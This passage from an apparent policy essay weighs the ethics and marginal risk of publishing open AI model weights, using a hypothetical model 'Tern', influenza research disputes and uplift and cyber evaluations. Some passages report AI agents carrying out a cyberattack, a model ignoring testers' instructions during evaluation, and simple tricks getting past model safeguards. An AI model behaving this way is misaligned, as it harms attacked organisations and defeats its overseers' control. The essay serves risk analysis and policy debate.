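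However, this ground mainly protects people who already have a copy. It gives the teacher a strong claim against a state that wants to delete Tern from her computer, but hardly any claim to receive it. It is therefore much easier to justify a developer withholding an unpublished model than a government confiscating copies.

The defeasible view also softens the awkward result that Stallman's principles permit keeping Tern secret but condemn hosting it. If stronger duties can outweigh the wrong of hosting, the company may keep the website open for the schoolchildren and withhold the weights to save lives. The FSF already reasons somewhat like this when it excuses developers who withhold medical records. But an outweighed duty still has force. On one reading of Ross, the person who breaks it owes an apology or compensation, so the company would owe the public the nearest safe substitute, perhaps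 a filtered Tern that people could download.

### Pens and fertiliser

Stallman compares software to a pen because both are "generally useful". A right to general tools may not cover a tool especially suited to mass killing, since nobody thinks that selling pens obliges a shop to sell kits for making nerve gas.

Tern is both kinds of thing. Almost all its uses are harmless, but so are almost all uses of pens, so counting uses does not help to classify it. How much the tool adds to the worst use matters more. A torturer without a pen can give the order aloud, but the killer in the imagined case could do nothing without Tern.

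Ammonium nitrate is a better comparison for Tern than a pen is. It feeds crops, but terrorists have also used it in large bombs. The European Union lets farmers buy it in concentrated form but generally forbids sales to the public, who can still buy weaker fertilisers. Gardeners lose little, and few people would take the restriction to mean that fertiliser is a weapon or see it as an insult to farmers. The comparison is imperfect because anyone who has Tern's weights can keep copying them, whereas fertiliser gets used up.

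Because Tern is generally useful, the public has a claim to the abilities that make it useful. If the company can separate these from the dangerous one, it can publish them and withhold the rest, as the European Union does with fertiliser. The pen argument gives no reason to object to this. If the company cannot separate them, it must release both or neither, and calling Tern a tool or a weapon will not settle which. Such inseparability may become the usual case in biology, where useful and dangerous abilities often overlap.

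### Responsibility for what other people do

If a murderer used Tern to kill people, the murderer's free decision would not by itself excuse the company for publishing it. A shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife is ordinarily not to blame for a stabbing, because he doesn't know the customer's plan and the customer could buy a knife next door. But if the customer announced the plan at the counter, the shopkeeper would be partly to blame for selling the knife, even though the customer's decision was just as free.

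In the imagined case, the company does not know which user will commit murder, but it knows that one of them probably will. Car makers are in a similar position, since they can be certain that people will die in their cars. But most people exposed to that risk also benefit from cars, governments license drivers, and manufacturers can recall faulty cars.

Many deontologists apply the strict prohibition on killing only to killing itself, not to enabling someone else to kill. If they are right, the company would not violate the prohibition by publishing the weights, but it doesn't follow that the company may publish them. The usual view is that when an act falls outside the strict prohibitions, a person may decide whether to do it by weighing the consequences, and here the consequences favour withholding the weights.

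The distinction between harming and allowing harm matters more when lives are at stake on both sides. Suppose published copies of Tern would also save 7,000 people through better diagnosis. If publishing counts as harming the murderer's victims, Ross's stricter duty applies, and saving 7,000 lives is not enough to justify 6,000 expected deaths. If publishing only allows someone else to harm them, the company may compare the numbers and publish. Publishing seems closer to harming, because the company's own act gives the murderer the weights, but it is still quite different from killing.

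The company cannot assume that withholding Tern is blameless either. If it keeps Tern private, those 7,000 patients die of diseases that Tern would have caught. Most deontologists consider failing to save people less serious than harming them. Their critics think letting someone die when it is easy to save them can be as blameworthy as killing. If the critics are right, a developer needs as good a justification for withholding a model as for releasing it.

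### Scanlon on reasons and means

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon considered a similar problem for speech in *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972). He wanted to explain why a state may not ban some speech even when it leads to harm. His "Millian Principle", named after John Stuart Mill, rules out two justifications for a legal restriction. The state may not restrict speech on the grounds that it would give people false beliefs, or that it would lead them to do harm merely by persuading them that the harmful acts were worth performing.

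*Expression, Tolerance, and Autonomy* (Godfrey-Smith, 2026) explains Scanlon's argument that a legitimate state has only the powers citizens could grant while still regarding themselves as autonomous. In his view, autonomous people decide for themselves what to believe and which reasons to act on. They know they will make mistakes, but would not let the state prevent them by controlling what others may tell them.

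The principle would protect a pamphlet arguing that people ought to poison a city, but Scanlon did not want it to protect instructions for doing so. He imagined a misanthropic inventor who discovers how anyone could make nerve gas in a kitchen and wants to publish the recipe. Scanlon thought it just as clear that the law could stop the inventor from handing out the recipe as from handing out the gas. He distinguished speech that moves people to act by giving them what they take to be good reasons from speech that gives them the means to do what they wanted to do anyway. Someone who acts on the pamphlet has first judged its argument, and this judgement comes between the author and the harm, whereas the recipe's reader has already decided to kill and lacks only the method.

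Godfrey-Smith finds it notable that Scanlon had to do "some footwork" to deal with the inventor. It is also unclear whether the distinction between reasons and means always works. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, *Scanlon's "A Theory of Freedom of Expression"* (2012), give the example of telling a robber that a certain bank has lax security, which is both a reason to rob that bank and a means of robbing it. The distinction also does not follow the amount of harm, since a book that persuades a nation to massacre a minority can cause more deaths than a recipe.

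A person who runs Tern can ask it to defend a political party or to explain why a cell culture died, so its weights can supply both arguments and technical help. Under the Millian Principle, which Scanlon proposed in 1972, a state deciding whether to ban Tern could count the deaths that its technical help would cause but not those that its persuasive essays would cause. The state therefore could not justify a ban as a way to stop political falsehoods, but it could justify one as a way to stop nerve gas, even though the ban would also deprive people of Tern's arguments. The principle only limits which harms a state may cite. It does not protect any particular act of expression, and Scanlon expected the state to consider the value of the expression it was restricting as well.

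Scanlon abandoned the main idea within a decade. In *Freedom of Expression and Categories of Expression* (1979), he worried that the principle would rule out laws against deceptive advertising and the ban on televised cigarette advertisements. Others doubted its foundation, including Darwall, who asks in *Contractualism, Root and Branch* why an autonomous person could not accept breaches of the principle for the greater good. Scanlon's revised theory starts from the interests of participants, audiences and bystanders, and treats the right to free expression as a means of protecting those interests. He later wrote that "the only balancing is balancing of interests", and that the result of this balancing defines the rights.

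The people who might die because of Tern are bystanders, and the revised theory counts their interests from the start. But Scanlon's moral theory compares the reasons of individuals and does not add up everyone's gains and losses. If the 6,000 expected deaths could fall on anyone in a world of eight billion, each person's chance of dying is less than one in a million, which is about the risk of a long car journey. A better tutor might well be worth that risk to a schoolchild. But if the comparison is made after the attack, each victim has lost their life. Philosophers who share Scanlon's approach disagree about which comparison to use, so his revised theory supports withholding Tern less clearly than one might expect.

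The 1979 essay also gives reasons to trust governments with some restrictions more than others. According to Godfrey-Smith, Scanlon accepted laws against false advertising partly because the truth is fairly easy to establish and governments take sides less among companies than among parties or religions. Similarly, it is easier to test whether a model helps people grow a virus than whether its political answers are true, and few governments are biased in favour of people who want to poison others. By the same reasoning, a government should have no power to ban a model for its answers about that government.

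### Two disputes about influenza research

Biologists have already had to decide whether to publish results that might help someone cause a pandemic. In October 2005, Jeffery Taubenberger and colleagues published the last part of the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed perhaps 50 million people. They had recovered the sequence from preserved tissue and from a body buried in Alaskan permafrost. The same week, a team led by Terrence Tumpey at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that it had rebuilt the virus and tested it in mice.

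Shortly before the journals *Nature* and *Science* published the papers, American health officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a new panel of outside experts, to review them. The board voted unanimously for publication because it thought the research would help scientists recognise and treat dangerous strains. The board could only advise, and Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, said afterwards that he would have published the paper even if the board had objected.

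Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy condemned the decision in the *New York Times*, calling the sequence the design of a weapon of mass destruction. They wanted governments to let only vetted scientists see it. Kurzweil was an inventor, and Joy had written much of an early version of the Unix operating system that universities shared along with its source code, so neither man was hostile to technology or to sharing.

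There is no public record of anyone using the sequence as a weapon, and the research brought benefits, such as later experiments finding that a vaccine against the 2009 pandemic strain protected mice from the 1918 virus. But twenty-one years without an attack is weak evidence against an event that might happen once a century. Making a virus from its sequence has also become cheaper since 2005, and nobody can withdraw the sequence. The board had to judge a danger that would depend on the tools other people had in the future, and anyone who publishes model weights faces the same problem.

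The board was more cautious in 2011. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had separately done the same with a virus carrying H5N1's surface protein. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. In December the board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. Officials planned to give those details to scientists who needed them.

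In January 2012, thirty-nine influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments. The next month, participants at a World Health Organization meeting, most of them influenza specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. They thought the details would help countries watch for dangerous mutations, and that no one could quickly set up a system for sharing them only with the right people. In March the board considered revised papers, which made clear that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and by twelve to six for publishing Fouchier's. One of the six, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had designed the March meeting to produce that result.

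The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before sending his final manuscript to *Science*. He applied under protest and received the licence in April. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

These disputes show that scientists committed to openness can accept a delay and outside review without giving up the presumption that they will publish. The board wanted a middle course, something like supervised access, but nobody had built a system for it before the papers were finished, so the choice became publication or suppression. An AI company that plans to share Tern with vetted laboratories would have to build its system before it finishes Tern. Weights might also be harder to judge than a paper like Fouchier's, which the board could read in full, because nobody can list everything Tern might tell a persistent user.

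### Tiny chances of vast harm

A critic can object that if a large enough harm overrides a freedom, a tiny chance of an even larger harm should override it too. Suppose someone claims there is a one-in-100-million chance that a chemistry textbook will lead to the death of all eight billion people. The expected loss is 80 lives, which is more than most textbooks could be shown to save. The same reasoning would justify suppressing nearly any book or program, because no one can prove that the chance is zero.

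One reply is that the textbook has an equally tiny chance of inspiring a chemist who prevents the same catastrophe. Without evidence that one outcome is more likely than the other, neither possibility is a reason to act.

Requiring a standard of evidence deals with the problem more directly. Before restricting Tern, the company or the state would have to show more than that someone can imagine it leading to disaster. It might show, for instance, that novices with Tern did much better at a relevant laboratory task than novices with a search engine. The case for restricting the textbook would not meet this standard. However, the company or the state should not have to wait for an actual attack before restricting Tern.

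A rule for small chances of mass deaths should ignore those that rest on no evidence and judge the well-supported ones together. Ignoring every chance below some fixed size would be simpler, and ordinary morality partly does this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether a person who has promised to meet someone for lunch may go for a drive that slightly raises the chance of missing it, and most people would surely say yes. But small chances add up. If 1,000 releases each carried an independent one-in-1,000 chance of a mass killing, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent, yet a rule that ignored each chance because it was small would permit every release.

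### Exceptions that grow

A freedom can also erode gradually. Once a government is allowed to restrict models that help people cause pandemics, officials may ask for the same power over models that help burglars, then over those that infringe copyright or embarrass a minister. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this argument as it applies to free speech and cites wartime bans on sedition, which governments used against legitimate protest. The concern applies even if today's officials are honest, because their successors inherit the power.

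The influenza cases offer some support for the worry that temporary restrictions grow. The researchers planned to pause their work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In 2014 the American government stopped funding certain experiments on influenza and extended the pause to the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. But the restriction did not simply keep growing, because in 2017 the government replaced the funding pause with a review of individual projects.

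A narrow rule would be harder to expand. It could name the abilities it covers, such as practical help with making pathogens that can cause epidemics, and restrict nothing else. Scanlon's distinction provides a principled boundary, because officials could not use a rule against supplying the means for mass killing to justify suppressing opinions. Extending the rule to copyright would require a new decision that opponents could see and fight.

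Under the Supreme Court of Canada's test for limits on constitutional rights, the method of restriction must also be justified. It must be rationally connected to its aim, impair the right as little as possible, and have benefits in proportion to its harms. A ban on publishing any version of Tern would fail the second requirement if publishing a version with the dangerous knowledge removed would be nearly as safe as publishing none.

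An expiry date would make the government justify the restriction again after, say, two years. This helps only if legislators actually reconsider the restriction before renewing it. The US Congress set sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005, then made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. Expiry is also especially risky for weights, because if a restriction lapses while legislators are busy, a developer may publish immediately, and no later vote can recall the copies. A safer rule would keep the restriction in force for a short, fixed period while an independent body examined new evidence, then end it unless that body found that the danger remained.

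## How much danger an open release adds

An independent body deciding whether to keep Tern's weights closed would have to estimate the marginal risk of releasing them, which is the danger the release adds to what people could already do without it. Knowing that Tern can help a poisoner would not be enough, because libraries and last year's open-weight models can too.

### The framework of 2024

Kapoor of Princeton, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and colleagues gave the idea its usual form in 2024. They asked anyone who claims that open models endanger people to take six steps: name the threat, including who would attack and how; estimate the risk without open models; describe the existing defences; show that open models add to the risk; judge how easily people could defend against the added risk; and state the uncertainties and assumptions.

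The danger an open release adds can depend on the threat. Kapoor and colleagues thought that open models added little to the danger from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had other tools and defenders could use the models too. They thought open models added substantially to the danger from sexual images made without consent. Later evidence supports their view on images. Bengio and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

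In biology they mainly found a lack of evidence. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had warned that language models could help people make biological weapons. But members of the team told Princeton Engineering (2024) that the information the MIT researchers got from open models was also on the internet, some of it on Wikipedia. OpenAI and the research institute RAND then ran studies that added the comparison the earlier work lacked, with people who had only the internet. Neither found that people with a language model did significantly better, according to a summary by Stanford's AI institute, HAI. In OpenAI's study, which had 100 participants, GPT-4 improved average accuracy by less than one point on a ten-point scale.

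That was a fair account of the models of the time. The six steps are still useful, but several of the answers have changed.

The choice of comparison has also become more contentious. A supporter of open weights may conclude that Tern adds little danger by comparing it with the best open-weight model already available, while a critic may conclude that it adds a lot by comparing it with hosted models whose safeguards stop most attackers. Zhang notes that researchers often struggle to agree on a baseline. NIST, the American standards agency, has not finished its guidance for measuring uplift and is taking comments on a draft until 22 February 2027.

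### A worked example

Suppose that 100 groups or individuals a year seriously attempt to kill thousands of people with a pathogen, and that 0.1 per cent of them succeed. The expected number of successes is 0.1 a year. If publishing Tern raises the success rate to 0.3 per cent, the expected number rises to 0.3 a year. The marginal risk is the difference, 0.2 a year, or one additional success every five years on average. If each success killed 10,000 people, the release would add 2,000 expected deaths a year. The chance of at least one success within ten years would rise from 63 to 95 per cent.

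All these inputs are invented, and 100 serious attempts a year is probably far too many for biology. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Successes a year without Tern | With Tern | Added by Tern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 attempts, success rate rises from 0.1% to 0.3% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Only 5 attempts a year | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.01 |
| Tern encourages 50 more people to try | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
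| An older open model already gives a rate of 0.25% | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Better controls on materials stop two thirds of the attempts that would have succeeded | 0.033 | 0.1 | 0.067 |

If there are five attempts a year, Tern adds one successful attempt per century. Halving the number of attempts halves the marginal risk, so the risk depends partly on how many would-be mass murderers there are, which no test of the model can measure.

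The success rate also depends on materials. Suppose an attacker must plan the work, do it in a laboratory, and get supplies without attracting the police, and has a one in ten chance of managing each. The chance of managing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. If Tern triples the chance of planning well, the total rises to 0.3 per cent. Even a perfect plan would raise it only to 1 per cent, because the laboratory work and the supplies would be as hard as before. If DNA suppliers screened orders well enough to cut the chance of getting supplies by two thirds, the total would fall from 0.3 per cent back to 0.1 per cent, even with Tern freely available.

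The added danger also depends on whose chances the model improves. Suppose 10 of the 100 attempts come from trained biologists, who succeed 0.91 per cent of the time, and 90 from novices, who succeed 0.01 per cent of the time. Together they still produce 0.1 successes a year. Tripling the novices' chances would raise the total only to 0.118, while tripling the biologists' chances would raise it to 0.282. If Tern could bring every novice up to the biologists' present level, the total would be 0.91. A model therefore adds much more danger if it replaces years of training than if it slightly improves attempts that would almost certainly fail. Studies of novices are most useful for telling these two cases apart, but they can miss the help a model gives to people who already know some biology.

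Zhang proposes that developers write down such assumptions before testing. Under his scheme, they describe an attacker by technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. Without that description, two laboratories can test the same model and report opposite conclusions because they imagined different attackers.

### What models do for novices in biology

In April 2025, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and colleagues published a 322-question test on troubleshooting virology experiments. It covers practical knowledge that scientists seldom write down. Virologists who answered questions in their own specialities, with internet access, averaged 22 per cent. OpenAI's o3, a closed model, scored 44 per cent and outscored 94 per cent of the virologists.

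Whoever writes a test question picks out the details that matter. A beginner at a laboratory bench may not notice those details, and so may never mention them to the model. Researchers therefore began to test how people perform with a model's help, as well as how models perform alone.

One such study, which Scale AI and SecureBio published in early 2026, gave novices eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Some novices had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks. Novices with language models were about 4.2 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). Experts had attempted four of the sets using the internet, and the novices with models beat them on three. Models working alone often did better still, which suggests that the novices did not know how to get the most out of them. For this kind of work, the 2024 finding that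 models add little to a search engine no longer holds.

The research organisation Active Site got a different result when it tested laboratory work in a randomised trial of 153 novices between June and August 2025. All the participants attempted laboratory tasks that together represented part of the work of producing a virus. One group had leading language models and the internet, while the other had only the internet. Active Site had registered its plan beforehand, and the investigators did not know which group each participant was in.

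Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent of those with models succeeded and 55 per cent of those without, but even that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Pooling the results, the team estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

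Those figures show that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists in a few weeks. A more modest effect is still possible, because a trial in which nine people finish cannot distinguish a useless model from one that improves the odds of success by half. In the worked example, multiplying the chance of success in the laboratory by 1.4 would raise the expected number of successes from 0.1 to 0.14 a year. Using the ends of the range instead of 1.4 would give 0.07 and 0.26.

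The participants also had less time than a patient attacker would, and models have improved since. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, had hacking abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released in February 2026, about six months after the trial ended. Hacking skill doesn't prove that a model would be a better laboratory tutor, but models are improving so quickly that the trial's result is a poor reason for confidence about those of late 2026. Zhang adds that Anthropic, after extensive tests of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, could not confidently rule out that it would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Such programs are more capable than the novices in these trials and start with a better chance of success.

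### OpenAI's worst-case test

These studies measured how much models help people, whether or not the weights are public. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure how much danger releasing the weights would add. To simulate a skilled, well-funded attacker who downloads the weights, its researchers trained the larger gpt-oss model to comply with harmful requests and to perform as well as possible on biological tasks using web browsing. They separately trained it to solve hacking problems.

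The retrained model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already judged below its own threshold for high biological or cyber risk. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology with other open-weight models, but would not add greatly to it. Zhang reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 did about as well on the test of practical laboratory knowledge. The best models, open and closed, came within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

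This was a better test than asking the original model dangerous questions and counting its refusals, because it examined the version that would worry people after a release and compared it with open models that attackers already had. The comparison with existing models is its weak point. If several open models are already close to expert level on a test, another one adds little, but the same scores suggest that the existing models may be a problem. The test also involved no novices in a laboratory, so it could not show how much the model's answers would help someone there. Its result is not evidence that the stronger open models that followed are safe.

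### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Testers can measure a model's ability in hacking more directly than in biology, by giving it a simulated network to attack and seeing how far it gets. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, did this in July 2026 for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The simulated attack had 32 steps, and a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. The institutes also gave each model 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser and asked it to build working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, including credit for partial progress, but never gained full control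 of the target. The leading models gained full control for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended business systems by itself once someone gave it access. They warned that the simulated network was easier to attack than a real one, because nobody was defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

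Z.AI's GLM-5.3 followed in August. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported the company's claim that the model scored 54.4 per cent on the same Chrome test, compared with 78 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos 5. In another test, GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack-building tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. With the extra four hours, GLM-5.3 completed only 25 more tasks and Mythos 5 completed 66 more, so the closed model made better use of the time.

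In September, Anthropic published its own tests comparing GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it had announced in April and shared only with selected defenders (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts and Mythos in 14 per cent, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the test, but did not work on Claude models with their safeguards in place. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release had significantly increased the hacking abilities available to malicious people, and that defenders could use those abilities too.

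The figures on safeguards are striking, but they matter less to marginal risk because someone with the weights could have trained out even perfect refusals. It matters more that a model anyone can download came close to matching one that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general access less than five months earlier.

Anthropic sells hosted access and competes with Z.AI, but others found similar results. According to AsiaOne, the American standards agency called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an open model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment, though the tests differed. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according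 to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026).

Irregular's report also gives a reason to doubt high scores. GLM-5.3 reached correct answers by repeatedly reproducing code from memory, which the testers had told it not to do. A model that remembers published solutions may do worse on a flaw nobody has written about. That could explain part of the difference between GLM-5.3's high scores on well-known tests and its 3 successes out of 13 in Irregular's scenarios, though the scenarios were also longer.

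These tests give good evidence that GLM-5.3 made serious hacking easier, but only indirect evidence about mass-casualty harm. Shutting down a region's water supply for long enough to kill people is much harder than breaking into a browser or an office network, partly because operators can switch to manual control and engineers can repair equipment.

### Replies from supporters of open models

Supporters of open weights accept that capable models can help attackers, but many think that critics overlook how these models also help defenders. In July 2026, for example, Hugging Face used open models to analyse a cyberattack. The attackers were OpenAI's own AI agents, according to The Decoder. Closed models had been no help because questions about the incident triggered the filters meant to stop hackers, according to an article in *MIT Technology Review* that October, summarised by *Media Monitor*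 (2026).

The incident complicates the view that closed models are safer, because closed models under their developer's control carried out the attack and the safeguards on other closed models hindered the victim. An open release can therefore reduce some risk as well as add it, and an estimate of marginal risk has to count both. A developer could make its safeguards less of an obstacle to defenders by approving security teams in advance, but a small company may not have applied before it is attacked.

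AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* focuses on the burden of proof, arguing that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that they cannot reduce by less burdensome means. It also argues that regulators should weigh "proven risks" against benefits. By that standard, the evidence about GLM-5.3 is mixed. Several testers have shown that the model can build attacks, but the real-world damage it adds is still inferred from those tests.

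The standard works better for hacking than for pandemics, because small hacking incidents can provide proof before a catastrophe. In the worked example, publishing Tern would add 2,000 expected deaths a year, yet most likely nothing would happen in the first year.

### How far open models trail closed ones

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds the earliest closed model that matched an open model's score and counts the months between the two releases. Its main set has 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst with no security training could solve to ones that need an expert with over ten years' experience. It also uses simulated networks like the one in the Kimi K3 test. The results depend on the model, the subject and the tester.

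| Who measured | Open-weight model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, in 2025 | Leading open models | General | 6 to 12 |
| UK AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
| CAISI (2026) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Almost 7 |
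| NIST, reported by AsiaOne | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 |

Epoch AI's more recent general estimate of the gap is also about four months. The gap seems to have shrunk, though not on every measure. American and British testers both examined DeepSeek V4 Pro, and their results differ by three months because they tested different things. The Open Source Initiative cites a 3 per cent gap in coding by some measures, but a small difference in scores can hide a large difference in ability if both models score near the top of the test.

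UK AISI thinks its method slightly underestimates open models, because the testers did not try to tune them for the tasks. An attacker would have a strong incentive to tune them.

A four-month lag matters more when models improve quickly. UK AISI recorded some of the largest jumps it has measured in models' hacking ability in April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. In its study of the lag that summer, AISI warned that it was not yet clear whether open models would make the same jumps. Weeks later, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests.

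People who want restrictions value the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. While only closed models have a dangerous ability, defenders can use it under supervision and attackers mostly cannot. If the gap shrinks from eight months to four, a hospital has half as long to update its systems. Their case for withholding weights also depends on the gap, because keeping Tern private delays attackers only until an open developer catches up.

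Supporters of open weights use the same numbers to argue that open models are good enough for most work and that one company's restraint achieves little. But a small gap also weakens their claim that an open release is harmless because better models already exist. Those better models are mostly behind safeguards. An attacker who cannot get past the safeguards gains the full improvement over the previous open model, which for GLM-5.3 was large in hacking. The release adds much less for someone who can get past them, perhaps with a stolen account.

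A cheap open model can lead to more attacks even if it doesn't make each attempt more likely to succeed. UK AISI estimated that one long run against a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A criminal group can afford any of these once, but the cheaper models make it practical to attack thousands of targets.

### Attack and defence in hacking

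A hacker can easily retry a failed attack. Kimi K3 finished the simulated attack once in ten attempts. If each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, a group that ran the model 20 times against similar networks would have an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^20) of succeeding at least once. The chance would be lower against a well-run company, whose staff would notice failed attacks and block the next one, but perhaps not much lower against a small clinic.

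Defenders can also act first. The organisations to which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. But if they had repaired 99 per cent of 10,000 flaws before GLM-5.3 appeared, 100 would have been left. Zhang points out that an attacker needs only one flaw, and adds that defenders cannot yet trust AI tools enough to deploy them in the systems most at risk. He cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards expecting AI to favour attackers, at least in the short term.

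There is some evidence on the other side, since open models have caught up faster at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security firms found GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering flaws. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both at turning flaws into attacks, according to Axios. Defenders mostly need to find and repair flaws, while attackers also have to exploit them, so an open model that is good at finding flaws and mediocre at exploiting them helps defenders more. GLM-5.3's progress at exploiting flaws is worrying partly because it reduces this advantage.

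On balance, an open model with strong hacking skills probably helps the maintainers of modern, frequently updated software if they have already had a few months with a similar model. It probably endangers organisations that cannot update quickly. Mass-casualty harm from hacking would most likely come through these organisations, so the worst risk can grow even if the average effect on computer security is good.

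### Attack and defence in biology

Someone who fails to grow a pathogen loses weeks of work and expensive supplies, and every new order could make a supplier or neighbour suspicious. They can't retry as quickly or cheaply as a hacker can. This is a real protection and one reason AI models' high scores on virology tests have not led to epidemics.

The defender gains less from the model, though. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence being published in January 2020, but American regulators authorised the vaccine only in December. Almost all of that time went on trials, manufacturing and review. If Tern had cut the design work to an hour, the vaccine would have arrived only a few days sooner. A novice attacker's main obstacle may well be knowledge, and Tern could save them years of learning. Amodei also expects defence against pathogens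 to be slower than attack, and the history of the vaccine supports him on this point.

AI could help defenders in other ways, such as spotting an outbreak early in hospital records or checking DNA orders for dangerous sequences. Much of that work can use smaller models, or hosted ones that a public health agency can usually get permission to use, so publishing Tern's weights would add little to it.

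Biology also gives people less opportunity to learn from failure. Criminals attack computers every day, and defenders learn from those attacks how to repair their systems. But the first successful attack with an engineered pathogen might be the catastrophe. An open release is therefore harder to justify for a measured improvement in a model's biology abilities than for the same improvement in hacking, even though the evidence of improvement is much stronger in hacking.

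### What real attacks show

Attackers have already used open-weight models. In July 2025, Ukraine's government computer-emergency team reported malicious software, emailed to officials, that got instructions from one of Alibaba's open Qwen models as it ran. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state hacking group. Attackers have also used closed models. That November, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Both were espionage operations, and neither is known to have killed anyone.

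Known cases are a poor guide to which kind of model attackers prefer, because attacks that use hosted models are easier to detect than attacks that use local copies. Anthropic discovered the operation because it ran on Anthropic's own service, where staff could see the requests and close the accounts. The Ukrainian case left similar traces because the software reached Qwen through Hugging Face's servers. If the attackers had run a copy on their own computers, investigators might never have learned that AI was involved.

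A lack of mass-casualty attacks would also be weak evidence of safety, because models with strong laboratory knowledge have been public for less than two years. In the worked example, the chance of a year without a successful attack is about 90 per cent if nobody publishes Tern and 74 per cent if somebody does, so one quiet year would do little to show whether the release was dangerous. Ten quiet years would be much stronger evidence, because their chance is 37 per cent if Tern is unpublished and 5 per cent if it is published.

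*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that extremists' use of AI will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among its most important uses. That is plausible for most terrorist groups, which have generally preferred guns and bombs to weapons that require a laboratory. The danger from Tern comes from the unusual group that prefers laboratory weapons, and a forecast can be right about typical groups without accounting for that one.

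In October 2026, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center studied how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack, which they treated as still to come. Their paper, *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), makes nine falsifiable predictions about how such a cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur. Publishing them in advance is useful because, after an attack, both sides can easily say it confirmed what they already believed. But the predictions can be checked only after an attack, so years without one would not refute them.

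After such an attack, investigators could ask whether the attackers had downloaded a model or used a hosted one, whether they had removed its safeguards, and which step it had helped them with. To assess marginal risk, they would also have to test whether an older open model, or a closed one with its safeguards working, would have given the same help. If so, the release added little to the attack, even though the attackers used the model.

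## Whether governments can and should restrict open weights

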